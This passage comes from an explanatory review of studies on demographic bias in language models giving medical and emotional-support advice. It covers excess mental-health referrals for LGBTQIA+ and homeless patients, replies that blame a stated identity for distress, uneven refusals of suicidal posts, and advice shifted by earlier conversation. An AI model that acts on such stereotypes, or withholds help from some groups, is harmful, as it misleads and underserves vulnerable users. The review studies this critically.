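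### What "six to seven times" compares

The best-known figure from the published study is that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups "approximately six to seven times more often than clinically indicated", as quoted in Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People*. (LGBTQIA+ covers lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer, intersex and asexual people, among others.) The figure compares the recommendations with how often the patients needed an assessment, but *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* misreports it as a comparison with other groups of patients.

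The difference matters because a model may recommend too many assessments for all patients, labelled or not. Suppose physicians would assess 10 patients in 100, and a model recommends assessment for 30 when the patients have no label and 65 when they are labelled bisexual. The model then recommends 6.5 times as many assessments for bisexual patients as physicians would, but the label only slightly more than doubles the model's rate. The figure of six to seven is therefore good evidence of excessive referral, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

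### Income, housing and hospital care

In the published study, models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. The main differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

The preprint found the same pattern. Qwen-2-72B's average score for tests was 0.220 higher for high-income patients on the four-step scale. That is equivalent to moving 22 patients in 100 up by one step, or about 7 in 100 from no tests to an advanced scan. High-income patients were not necessarily better off, since a CT scan involves radiation and can reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to unnecessary procedures. But a low-income patient who needed a scan was more likely to miss it.

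Models also recommended more intensive treatment for homeless patients. Phi-3.5-mini's score rose by 0.230 and Qwen-2-7B's by 0.212, again on a four-step scale. The team counts this as bias, but part of the difference could be justified. A doctor might send a patient with pneumonia home with antibiotics if the patient has somewhere to rest and a phone for follow-up calls, but admit the same patient if they sleep outdoors. The models also recommended more intensive treatment for Black, Arab and transgender patients, where no such reason applies.

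Other studies have also found that a patient's social circumstances can change models' answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Chinese models, Qwen suggested transfer more often for uninsured patients. *Robust or Suggestible?* found that models often predicted a higher risk of harmful drug reactions for people with unstable housing or little education. Either circumstance might affect whether someone can take a drug safely, but the study also found wrong predictions in which the model's written reasoning cited the patient's background.

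### GPT-5

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 the same four questions, using 500 emergency vignettes, 32 labels and an unlabelled version. GPT-5 rated patients from several marginalised groups as more urgent and recommended less advanced testing for them. It flagged patients with several LGBTQIA+ labels for mental health screening in 100% of cases.

A rate of 100% means GPT-5 recommended screening for every patient with the label, whatever their symptoms. The label's effect is the difference between this rate and the rate for unlabelled patients. If GPT-5 also recommended screening for 90% of unlabelled patients, the label would add only 10 percentage points, and the main fault would be recommending screening to nearly everyone.

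The team concludes that GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures, partly because GPT-4o had flagged comparable groups 41–73% of the time. That comparison is doubtful because the range matches two increases in an average score reported in the preprint, 40.6% for transgender men and 73.3% for homeless patients. If the range comes from there, it can't be compared with a share of patients, and GPT-4o may already have flagged almost every homeless patient.

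GPT-5 did better on a different kind of test, *FairMedQA* (2025), which measured how much accuracy on medical questions varied between demographic groups. GPT-5 had the smallest gap of the models tested, at 3 percentage points, while the worst model's gap exceeded 19. The gap was 8 points smaller for GPT-5-mini than for GPT-4.1-mini. The two tests can disagree because a model may become better at finding the correct diagnosis and still recommend psychiatric screening for every gay patient when asked.

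GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the newest model known to have been given the Mount Sinai test. It is not known whether chatbots released in 2026 give the same answers.

### Stomach complaints, dizziness and pain

Several of the Mount Sinai researchers have since repeated the experiment in other fields of medicine. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 cases from a digestive-disease clinic, each in an unlabelled version and 33 labelled ones. Mental health referral again varied substantially with the label. The odds ratio for referral was 1.63 for Black homeless patients (95% interval 1.33 to 1.99), 1.50 for Black transgender women, 1.49 for low-income patients and 1.48 for unemployed ones.

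These effects are much smaller than GPT-4o's response to homelessness in the emergency cases. If a model referred 20% of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean it referred 27% of labelled ones. Doctors use psychological therapies for some bowel disorders, including irritable bowel syndrome, so a referral could be reasonable in some of the cases, but it would be just as reasonable for a patient with a job and a home.

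*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect. Twelve models answered five questions on each of 100 emergency cases, with every version run ten times, giving 2,040,000 answers. The models recommended mental health referral less often for homeless patients, by 7.7 percentage points, and for Black transgender women, by 12.2 points. They recommended a brain scan more often for low-income patients, by 4 points, although in the earlier experiments models had recommended fewer tests for them.

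| Experiment | Models | Label | Effect on mental health referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cases (preprint) | GPT-4o | Homeless | +84 points |
| Digestive complaints | Ten combined | Black and homeless | Odds ratio 1.63 |
| Dizziness | Twelve combined | Black and homeless | −9.1 points |
| Dizziness | Twelve combined | Homeless | −7.7 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain the dizziness result, because the runs were repeated and the intervals were narrow. The models may have referred many unlabelled patients because anxiety often causes dizziness, while "homeless" may have suggested another cause, such as alcohol or a head injury. The results don't support a general rule that models send homeless or transgender patients to psychiatrists too often. Whether a label raises or lowers referrals seems to depend on the complaint, the models or the wording of the question.

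The differences were largest when the cause of the dizziness was unclear, and Tessler and colleagues found that clearer diagnostic information reduced them. This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule. It also suggests that these differences may affect a user who gives a chatbot only a few vague symptoms more than a patient whose doctor enters full examination results.

*LLM-Guided Pain Management*, the largest of the follow-ups, collected 3.4 million answers from ten models about 1,000 patients in acute pain, half of whom had cancer. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the models recommended more or stronger opioids for homeless, Black and LGBTQIA+ patients but also rated them as more likely to become addicted. The models also gave low-income and unemployed patients higher risk scores, but recommended opioids for them less often. Addiction risk can't justify both patterns, because a higher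 risk should make a doctor more cautious with opioids in every group.

### Errors with and without LGBTQIA+ terms

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists in LGBTQIA+ health to write 38 prompts. Of these, 21 mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 17 did not. Some were one-line questions, such as whether lesbian women need Pap smears, and others were clinical notes followed by a task. Four models from 2024 answered the prompts, and three medical students read the complete answers and marked each one for safety, privacy, accuracy and bias.

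Depending on the model, 43–62% of answers were inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 47–65% when it did not. Inaccuracy was generally the most common fault in both groups. Many answers gave incomplete or outdated screening advice regardless of the patient's identity, and some still justified using race to estimate kidney function.

The models may have treated the groups differently despite the similar error rates. With 21 and 17 answers per model, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 32 percentage points. Four of the LGBTQIA+ prompts, including one about puberty blockers and one about vaginoplasty, also had no counterpart in the other set.

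The totals also don't show differences in the kind of error. When asked about a man with a runny nose and a cough whose notes mentioned several male partners, Claude 3 Haiku gave his sexual history as a reason to consider COVID-19 and suggested looking for respiratory signs of chlamydia and gonorrhoea. It did not mention sexually transmitted infections in the version of the case without that history. The same model declined to answer 3 of the 21 prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and none of the other 17.

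Models also made this type of mistake with details unrelated to identity. GPT-4o recommended an electrocardiogram for a healthy young basketball player partly because his notes said he was interested in cardiology. Models seem to treat personal details in general as medical clues, which may also be why adding "homosexual" to exam questions lowered their accuracy. Some details do more harm than others because they come with more damaging stereotypes.

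### Why ChatGPT Health showed no such effect

Omar and other members of the same Mount Sinai group also worked on the test of ChatGPT Health, but that test found no significant effect of gender or race. In the peer review of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the team described the product as resistant to biases that researchers had found in general-purpose models. The two sets of results are compatible even if the product is no more resistant than those models.

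The ChatGPT Health test had no gay, transgender or homeless patients, so it left out the labels with the largest effects. It did include income-related barriers to care, such as a lack of insurance, and these had no significant effect on triage.

The ChatGPT Health test also asked only how urgently the user should seek care. The emergency experiments found very little on that question either. A rise of 0.018, or 1.8 points, is far too small for the ChatGPT Health test to detect, since its main comparison had only 112 answers for each gender. Researchers would need more than 6,000 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small with unrelated cases. They would need fewer with matched cases, but still more than 112.

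The prompts also differed. ChatGPT Health received first-person messages, while the nine models received emergency vignettes with examination findings and a direct question about mental health assessment. Users who ask about back pain don't normally ask whether they need a psychiatrist, and none of these experiments shows how often a chatbot would raise the subject unprompted.

Forcing models to choose an answer may exaggerate the effect further. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* gives this warning about its own test, which made models name a single diagnosis. If it could answer in its own words, a model that chose "indicated" might have written only that the patient could mention any low mood to their doctor.

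### Group risk or stereotype

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people, which is the best defence of the extra referrals. When the team asked GPT-4o to explain its recommendations, its answers often included this reason. Even a modest difference in risk could justify different advice if it put only one group above the threshold for screening.

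The models' answers don't fit this defence well. In four of the five example cases in the preprint, at least five models also switched to recommending an assessment when the patient was heterosexual. Being heterosexual doesn't raise anyone's risk of depression, so the mention of sexuality itself must have caused some of the switches. The average effect was still larger for gay, bisexual and transgender patients, which could reflect a stereotype, a real difference in risk or both.

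The researchers also challenged GPT-4o on 40 cases in which it had recommended an assessment only for the labelled patient, and it reversed its recommendation in 24 of them. These reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because chatbots often change their answers when a user disagrees, whether or not the user is right.

Models may also misestimate how risk differs between groups, as Docking and colleagues' vignettes suggested. *PsychBench* (Keough, 2026) compared 28,800 patients simulated by four models with US health surveys. The patients were clinically plausible individually, but together they misrepresented how mental illness is distributed across demographic groups.

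Whether extra screening is warranted also depends on what it involves. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on prevention, recommends screening all adults for depression. A chatbot that follows this advice would suggest the same short questionnaire to every adult and would not need to know the user's sexual orientation. A psychiatric assessment in an emergency department is a bigger step because it takes time and can lead staff to blame a physical symptom on the patient's mind. Something about the individual should justify it, such as low mood, thoughts of suicide or confusion, which are reasons to assess any patient.

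Chang and colleagues separated prompts in which identity should affect care from those in which it should not. In one prompt of the first kind, a bisexual man asks about treatment and prevention 24 hours after condomless sex with a woman. If he also has male partners, a doctor might offer the antibiotic doxycycline, which lowers the risk of some sexually transmitted infections in men who have sex with men. None of the four models suggested it, although his stated orientation was a good reason to ask about his partners and offer the drug. The formal US guideline on doxycycline came out shortly after the test, but trial results were already public.

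## Emotional distress: when the chatbot treats identity as the cause

In the emergency-department experiments, labels such as "gay" led some models to recommend a psychiatric assessment for back pain. When someone asks a chatbot about emotional distress, stating an identity can also change how the chatbot explains the cause.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is gay and has barely slept since losing his job. The chatbot can acknowledge his identity by adding a helpline for LGBTQ+ people to its other suggestions. If it tells him that years of rejection have worn him down, it is attributing his distress to his identity, although he linked it only to losing his job. He can ignore a helpline he doesn't need, but a wrong explanation could distract him from the real problem or leave him feeling misunderstood.

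### One sentence added to a real post

In *CompAlssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested for such explanations with 1,307 social media posts. The writer expressed suicidal thoughts in 654 of them and was distressed but not suicidal in 153. The other 500 came from a separate collection about self-harm. The researchers left out posts that already mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality or a similar identity, then added a sentence such as "I'm Muslim." to the start of each post.

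Every post had 16 versions. Nine stated a marginalised identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant) and four a majority identity (straight, cisgender, white or Christian). Two said the writer was a student or a teacher, to show the effect of adding any personal detail, and one was the unchanged post. Six models answered each version under two sets of instructions, which produced about 251,000 replies. The basic instructions asked only for a kind, clear and helpful answer.

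Under these instructions, safety differed little between marginalised and majority identities. For each model, the rates of recognising suicide risk and of giving crisis resources, such as a helpline number, differed by at most 2 percentage points between the two groups. The differences between models were much larger. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk in about half of its replies, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in at least 96%.

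One gap between religions does not show in the averages. Llama-3.1-8B refused to engage with 17.4% of the suicidal posts when the writer was Muslim and 9.8% when the writer was Christian. Refusals included replies that only sent the writer elsewhere or offered generic reassurance. The gap of 50 posts is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also unlikely to reflect a bias against Muslims, because the rate was 17.6% for white writers and 14.2% when the post stated no identity, which makes the low rate for Christians the unusual one. In the other five models, the rates for Muslims and Christians were within 1.2 points of each other.

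### How often the models blamed identity

The models' explanations changed more than their safety behaviour. The table shows what percentage of replies to the suicidal posts presumed or suggested that the stated identity was a cause of the distress.

| Stated identity | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B | MedGemma-1.5-4B | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 14.4 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
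| Trans | 6.9 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Black | 5.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gay | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Latino | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Disabled | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Lesbian | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bisexual | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Muslim | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Christian | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
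| Straight | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Student | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| None | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Gemini and Qwen attributed the writer's distress to a marginalised identity in nearly 5% of replies on average, compared with 0.5% for majority identities. On the self-harm posts, Gemini attributed it to the writer being an immigrant 34% of the time.

Some replies contained almost the same sentence, with only the cause changed. One writer described recent surgery, trouble with rent and a strained relationship. The reply mentioned "financial worries" when the writer was white, but "your immigration status" when the writer was an immigrant. In another case, the model told a straight writer that they felt shame about their emotions, and a bisexual writer that they felt shame about their bisexuality.

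The models also treated identity as the cause more often when the writer was distressed but not suicidal. Across all six models, the rate for marginalised identities was 5.8% on non-suicidal posts and 1.9% on suicidal ones. Perhaps more of a reply goes to explanation when there is no crisis to address.

Another AI model, GPT-5-nano, classified each reply by whether it blamed the identity. One of the researchers checked 50 of these classifications and agreed with 24 of the 25 that flagged a reply and all 25 that did not. This is good evidence that most flagged replies did blame the identity, but 25 unflagged replies are too few to show how many cases the model missed. If just 2% of unflagged replies also blamed the identity, the true rate for marginalised identities on the suicidal posts would be about double the reported 1.9%.

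Posts in the "None" row stated no identity that a model could treat as the cause of distress, so the row gives an idea of how often the judge wrongly flagged replies. Gemini's rate there was 1.7%, higher than its rates for Muslims and Christians. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that models treat either religion as the cause. "I'm Christian" is also an imperfect match for "I'm Muslim", because some models read "Christian" as the writer's name. Goel and colleagues left those replies out of the Christian figures.

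The religions did differ in how often the models offered a resource specific to the writer's identity. This table combines all six models.

| Posts | Muslim: identity blamed | Christian: identity blamed | Muslim: specific resource | Christian: specific resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.3% | 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Distress only | 0.7% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Self-harm | 0.4% | 0.2% | 15.5% | 0.7% |

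The models were thus much more likely to acknowledge a Muslim writer's religion in this way, but hardly more likely to attribute the writer's distress to it. They attributed distress to identity most often for immigrants, yet offered them a specific resource in under 3% of replies to the suicidal and self-harm posts.

### What the clinicians' instructions changed

The researchers developed the second set of instructions with a clinician. Under these instructions, the model had to assess the risk silently and choose one of three kinds of reply. In a crisis, it had to express concern, briefly validate the person's feelings, give emergency contacts, and ask whether the person was safe and could reach help. It was not allowed to give general advice or try to solve the problem, and it had to keep the reply to about 150 words.

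With these instructions, 93–100% of replies included crisis resources. Blame on marginalised identities fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on the suicidal posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the self-harm posts. The instructions don't mention identity, so the models probably improved because they had less room to explain anything. The models also acknowledged identity less often. A short, fixed reply suits an emergency, but the instructions may work less well for someone who wants to talk through a bad month and needs a fuller reply.

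Disability was an exception. MedGemma attributed distress to disability slightly more often with the clinicians' instructions (1.8%) than without them (1.4%), and Qwen's rate fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%.

### ChatGPT's replies to LGBTQIA+ users

In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) had people rather than an AI model judge the replies. They took 50 questions that people had sent to a counselling website about depression, anxiety, self-esteem or break-ups. Each question had a version with no added identity, one from a straight person and one from an LGBTQIA+ person. In March 2026 they put every version to ChatGPT three times, which gave 450 replies.

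ChatGPT never refused to answer, and its practical advice was broadly similar in all three versions. But it mentioned the person's identity in its answers to 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and only 2 of the straight ones. The researchers judged the focus on identity unnecessary in 9 of the answers to LGBTQIA+ versions and none of the answers to straight ones, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

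A gay man asked how to cope with depression caused by chronic pain. ChatGPT told him "Don't isolate, especially as a gay man" and generalised about what many gay men rely on. A lesbian mother asked how to help her severely depressed daughter, and ChatGPT comforted the mother but gave practical advice only if she asked again. It gave that advice without a second request when the question stated no sexual orientation.

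These counts overstate how often a single user would see the problem, because a question counted if any of its three replies showed the behaviour. Nine questions out of 50 could mean as few as 9 replies out of 150, or 6%. The wording also differed between identities. The example for a straight user begins "I identify as straight", while the one for a lesbian user begins "I am a lesbian". An unusual phrase could affect the answer.

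The researchers used the ChatGPT app with its default settings, so its memory may have carried details from one test chat to another. This might explain why, when a woman asked whether the voices in her head would stop, ChatGPT answered as if she had said she was bisexual.

### The earlier finding of less empathy

Older research raised a different concern, that chatbots show too little empathy to some groups. In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 reply to mental health posts from Reddit and guess each writer's race from the post. Software trained to detect empathy scored the replies. The scores were 2–15% lower for writers GPT-4 took to be Black, and 5–17% lower for those it took to be Asian, than for writers it took to be white or whose race it couldn't guess.

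In the Financial Times' *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, warned that some patients could get much less supportive guidance "based purely on their perceived race by the model". The Reddit comparison can't establish that, because the groups wrote about different problems. The team also ran a matched test, adding a race and gender to 11 neutral posts, either outright or through hints. With these additions, GPT-4's average empathy scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the original posts. There was little sign of an effect, although a test of 11 posts could easily miss a modest one.

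*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Sabri, 2025) found that four families of models responded substantially differently to the same emotional experience depending on the person's age, gender and culture. In one example, the reply to a woman from a Confucian culture drew on her culture, while the reply to a man from an English-speaking culture focused on solving the problem. It isn't obvious who got better support.

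A reply can score higher on empathy by guessing at the cause of a person's distress. Gabriel and colleagues used a scoring system that gives credit for interpreting a person's experiences. As Goel and colleagues point out, a reply that attributes a Black writer's loneliness to racial expectations would earn this credit even if the writer had not mentioned such expectations.

### What discrimination can explain

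The best argument for a chatbot raising identity is that discrimination can damage mental health. Meyer (2003), in *Prejudice, Social Stress, and Mental Health in Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Populations*, combined earlier studies and found that mental disorders were more common in these groups than among heterosexual people. Meyer attributes this to *minority stress*, the extra stress that stigma and prejudice add to the stress everyone experiences. Its sources include violence and other acts of prejudice, expecting rejection, hiding one's orientation, and coming to believe society's negative views of oneself. Belonging to a supportive community can protect against this stress.

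A chatbot that ignored identity would fail some users. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for personal advice. One described looking for ways to cope "as someone dealing with society rejecting my sexuality". A reply that avoided their sexuality would miss what this person had asked about.

Researchers disagree about how much of the mental health gap between sexual minorities and heterosexual people comes from discrimination. Ujma, Haltigan and Bailey (2026), in *How much is sexual minority stress confounded with familial causes?*, combined 17 studies of twins and other siblings. If minority stress caused the whole gap, it should be as large between a gay person and their heterosexual identical twin as between gay and heterosexual people in general. The gap between twins was much smaller. The paper reports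 a 65.7% reduction, but its effect sizes (a gap of 0.408 in the population, and 0.227 less between twins) imply about 56%.

Ujma and colleagues conclude that genes or upbringing shared by both twins matter more than minority stress. But part of the shared distress could still come from prejudice, for example if other children bullied both twins or the family fought over one twin's sexuality. The remaining gap between twins could also come from minority stress.

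A chatbot doesn't have to settle this dispute, because an average difference between groups doesn't show why one person is distressed. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 straight people and 30 of every 100 gay people are depressed, and discrimination caused all 10 extra cases. A chatbot that blamed discrimination for every gay user's depression would be right about 10 people and wrong about 20. What the user has written is usually better evidence. Discrimination is a likely cause if a user says his parents threw him out for being gay, but less likely if he says he lost his job when a factory closed.

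Minority stress also concerns how other people treat someone, not the identity itself. Meyer quotes the psychiatrist Judd Marmor, who warned in 1980 against attributing gay people's distress to homosexuality itself. A chatbot reply that mentions "shame about your bisexuality" makes the identity sound like the cause of the distress.

Goel and colleagues call this pattern "compassionate othering", sympathy that treats someone mainly as a member of a group with presumed hardships. They acknowledge that an unsupported explanation may be true, and that some people might feel understood by it. They did not ask any users what they thought of the replies.

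### Asking before explaining

The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to ask users how they explain their own difficulties, as established methods of culturally informed care recommend doing with patients. But an experiment with human therapists shows that a question can also carry an assumption.

In *Microaggressions towards lesbian and transgender women*, Anzani, Sacchi and Prunas (2021) had 135 Italian psychotherapists listen to a recording of a new client, played by an actress, describing panic attacks. Only the first phrase changed between versions, presenting her as a straight, lesbian or transgender woman. The therapists rated how relevant various questions were, from 1 to 7. Questions about sexual identity, such as how the client had experienced discovering hers, averaged 3.3 for the straight client, 4.1 for the lesbian client and 4.6 for the transgender client.

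A chatbot that asks only gay users whether their sexuality is behind their panic would repeat this pattern. It could instead ask every user "What do you think is behind this?" and bring up identity if the answer suggests it is relevant. If a user has stated an identity, the chatbot could add that they are welcome to say whether it plays a part. This gives users who find discrimination hard to raise a chance to mention it, without telling them that it is the cause.

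If the user may be in immediate danger, the chatbot can address causes after asking whether they are safe and directing them to help. In a longer conversation, it matters a lot whether the chatbot drops a wrong explanation once the user corrects it. Goel and colleagues tested only single replies, so their results can't show whether it would.

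## Identity the user has not stated

People can ask a chatbot about a headache without mentioning their gender, race or religion and still give clues to all three. The chatbot's answer can depend on their wording, their earlier messages in the conversation and, when it has them, their name or saved memories.

A model may infer the user's identity and adapt its advice to it, or it may respond only to the wording or topic. If short sentences make a model less likely to recommend a doctor, a group that tends to write short sentences will get that recommendation less often, even if the model never infers anyone's identity.

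### Real conversations before a medical question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested for such effects with conversations that real people had held with chatbots. They used two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, and asked about law, politics, salaries and government benefits as well as health. The medical test had four steps:

1. They took 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a public collection in which 1,396 people had also reported their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and other details.
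2. They wrote 102 medical questions, each with a symptom, how long it had lasted, and a question such as "should I go to the doctor?" A doctor checked that the right answer did not depend on the user's identity.
3. They put every conversation before every question, as if the same user had gone on to ask about a symptom. This made about 817,000 prompts for each model.
4. They recorded the probability each model gave to "Yes" and to "No", and compared these probabilities between groups of users.

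The researchers read the probabilities directly, so they did not need repeated runs. The method can also detect shifts that most users would never see, such as a fall from 52% to 51%.

### Sensitivity and bias

Kearney and colleagues measured sensitivity and bias. *Sensitivity* is the share of questions on which a model's answers differ significantly between two groups. *Bias* is a consistent difference in one direction across all the questions, such as advising one group to seek care less often.

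This invented example gives the chance that two models advise care for users in groups A and B.

| Symptom | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Fever | 45% | 55% | 55% | 45% |
| Cough | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Rash | 40% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Back pain | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If every 10-point gap is statistically significant, both models have a sensitivity of 80%, because each model answers the two groups differently on four of the five symptoms. Model 1 has no bias, since its gaps cancel out and both groups average 53%. Model 2 is biased against group B, which averages 49% compared with 57% for group A. Model 1 can still harm people, because it is less likely to tell a person with a fever that they need care if they are in group A than if they are in group B.

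Sensitivity scores include some false positives. At the researchers' 5% threshold, about 5 of the 102 questions would count as sensitive by chance even if identity had no effect.

### Results for ethnicity, gender, age and religion

Llama 3 gave Black and white users significantly different answers on a little under half of the medical questions. Both models also tended to advise non-white users to seek care more often than they did white users, except for users of mixed ethnicity, whom they advised to seek care less often. Most of the Black people in PRISM are from Africa, so these results may reflect region as much as race, and they may not apply to Black Americans.

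Qwen3 showed the strongest bias in the medical test. It recommended seeking care to non-binary users significantly less often than to men, although PRISM includes few non-binary people.

Older users were also less likely to be advised to see a doctor, although serious illness is more common in old age. By contrast, Andreadis and colleagues found that when the prompt stated the patient's age, GPT-4 recommended urgent care more often for older patients.

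Kearney and colleagues report that both models were particularly sensitive to religion, age and region. In some of the five fields, the models changed their answers to at least half of the questions for groups in these categories. But the analysis of religion controlled only for the type of conversation, not for age, ethnicity or region. If Muslim and non-religious users in PRISM tend to live in different countries, their location could explain the difference in answers. High sensitivity also doesn't mean that followers of any religion got consistently worse advice.

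The two models tended to have similar medical biases across the identity groups, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They may have learned similar associations in training, but they also received the same conversations, so other differences between the groups' conversations could have pushed both models in the same direction.

The average effects were probably small. Kearney and colleagues measured bias as a change in the logarithm of the odds, and the scales on their charts for gender and ethnicity are marked only up to about 0.1. If a model would otherwise advise care half the time, an increase of 0.1 would raise that to 52.5%.

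Several features of the test could make the effects larger or smaller in real use:

- Some users may have named their identity in the earlier conversation, in which case the model did not have to guess it.
- The topic often changed abruptly, for example from a political argument to a sore throat.
- The models could answer only yes or no.
- For each symptom, the researchers chose the duration and question that made the model most uncertain, so a small influence could change the answer more easily than usual.
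- Every user asked the medical question in the same words, which removed any clues in how people describe symptoms.

### Topic as a stand-in for identity

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) largely repeated the experiment with three other models, the newest being Qwen3.6 27B. They randomly picked 50 questions per field, recorded the models' actual answers, and added 26,521 conversations from a second collection.

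Many differences between groups were statistically significant, but all were small. Even between the two groups whose answers differed most, at most 2 of the 50 answers changed, and on average fewer than one did. Medical questions produced fewer significant differences than questions about salaries, politics or benefits.

Individual conversations had much larger effects. In some fields, the share of "yes" answers differed by up to 50 percentage points depending on the preceding conversation. Its topic was generally the best predictor of the answers. Users were more likely to be advised to seek medical attention after discussing pets or an adventurous holiday, and less likely after asking for creative writing or discussing relationships.

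Owning a dog doesn't make a headache more urgent, so this variation is unwarranted. It can also lead to different advice for different groups. Users in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more often than other users did, and Neplenbroek and colleagues say this is why the models more often told these users to see a medical professional about the same symptoms.

Topic explains only part of the differences between groups. When the researchers added topic to their statistical model, the influence of demographic details fell by about 15% on average.

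The researchers also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess each user's identity from one PRISM conversation. It guessed gender correctly 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for always guessing the most common answer. For religion, it was correct 58.8% of the time, slightly below the 59.9% for the same baseline. It never guessed that a user was 55 or older. If a model can't identify Muslim or elderly users, correct guesses are unlikely to be the main reason it treats them differently.

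### Names, dialect and labels compared

A model may respond differently to a name that suggests the user is Black than to a dialect that suggests the same. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of signalling race on 4,440 medical prompts, as well as on legal and salary questions. The researchers added a typically Black or white name, an earlier conversation, or a label such as "User is a Black male", or rewrote the question in African American English. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

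The table shows how often two of the models identified the user as Black when the prompt contained each clue.

| Clue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

Llama 3.1 was 5 percentage points more likely to recommend care when it inferred that the user was Black rather than white. GPT-5.2 showed no such difference on medical questions. The reading difficulty of the text, measured by word and sentence length, affected the medical advice of all three models. Each additional school grade of difficulty changed the chance of a recommendation by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, though not always in the same direction.

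Dialect affected OLMo 2's answers more than those of the other models, even though OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black. This is the clearest evidence that a model's advice can change without the model inferring the user's identity.

Which group was better off often depended on the clue. For at least two of the three models, medical advice significantly favoured Black users with one clue and white users with another. If the direction found with most clues is taken as correct, a researcher who used only one clue would have got the direction of the racial difference wrong in about a third of cases across all three fields.

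Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found similar disagreement in seven models. They tested 24 combinations of a task and a type of identity (age, gender or race). When users stated their identity, the answers differed significantly between groups in 20 combinations. The answers differed in 9 when the model was given real earlier conversations, and in only 1 when its background instructions included a name.

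The differences between groups did not always run in the same direction as those Kearney and colleagues found, even though both studies took their medical questions from the same set. Older users were over 10 points more likely than younger ones to be told to seek care, but only when they stated their age. Non-binary users were also more likely to get this advice, the opposite of Qwen3's bias in the earlier study. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations for each identity, so their results for earlier conversations could depend heavily on which ones they chose. Even so, the disagreement makes it unsafe to assume that chatbots in general undertreat or overtreat either group.

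### What a model's internal numbers contain

A model can hold information about a user that never appears in its replies. As it processes text, it converts each word into a long list of numbers, which it then uses to predict the next word. Researchers look for the user's identity in these numbers with a *linear probe*, a simple formula they train separately from the model. For each possible group *k*, the probe calculates

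score = w_k · h + b_k

Here *h* is the model's list of numbers. The researchers fit *w_k* (a list of weights) and *b_k* (a constant) on conversations with users whose identity they know. The probe picks the group with the highest score. If it predicts well on new conversations, the numbers in *h* contain information about the user's identity.

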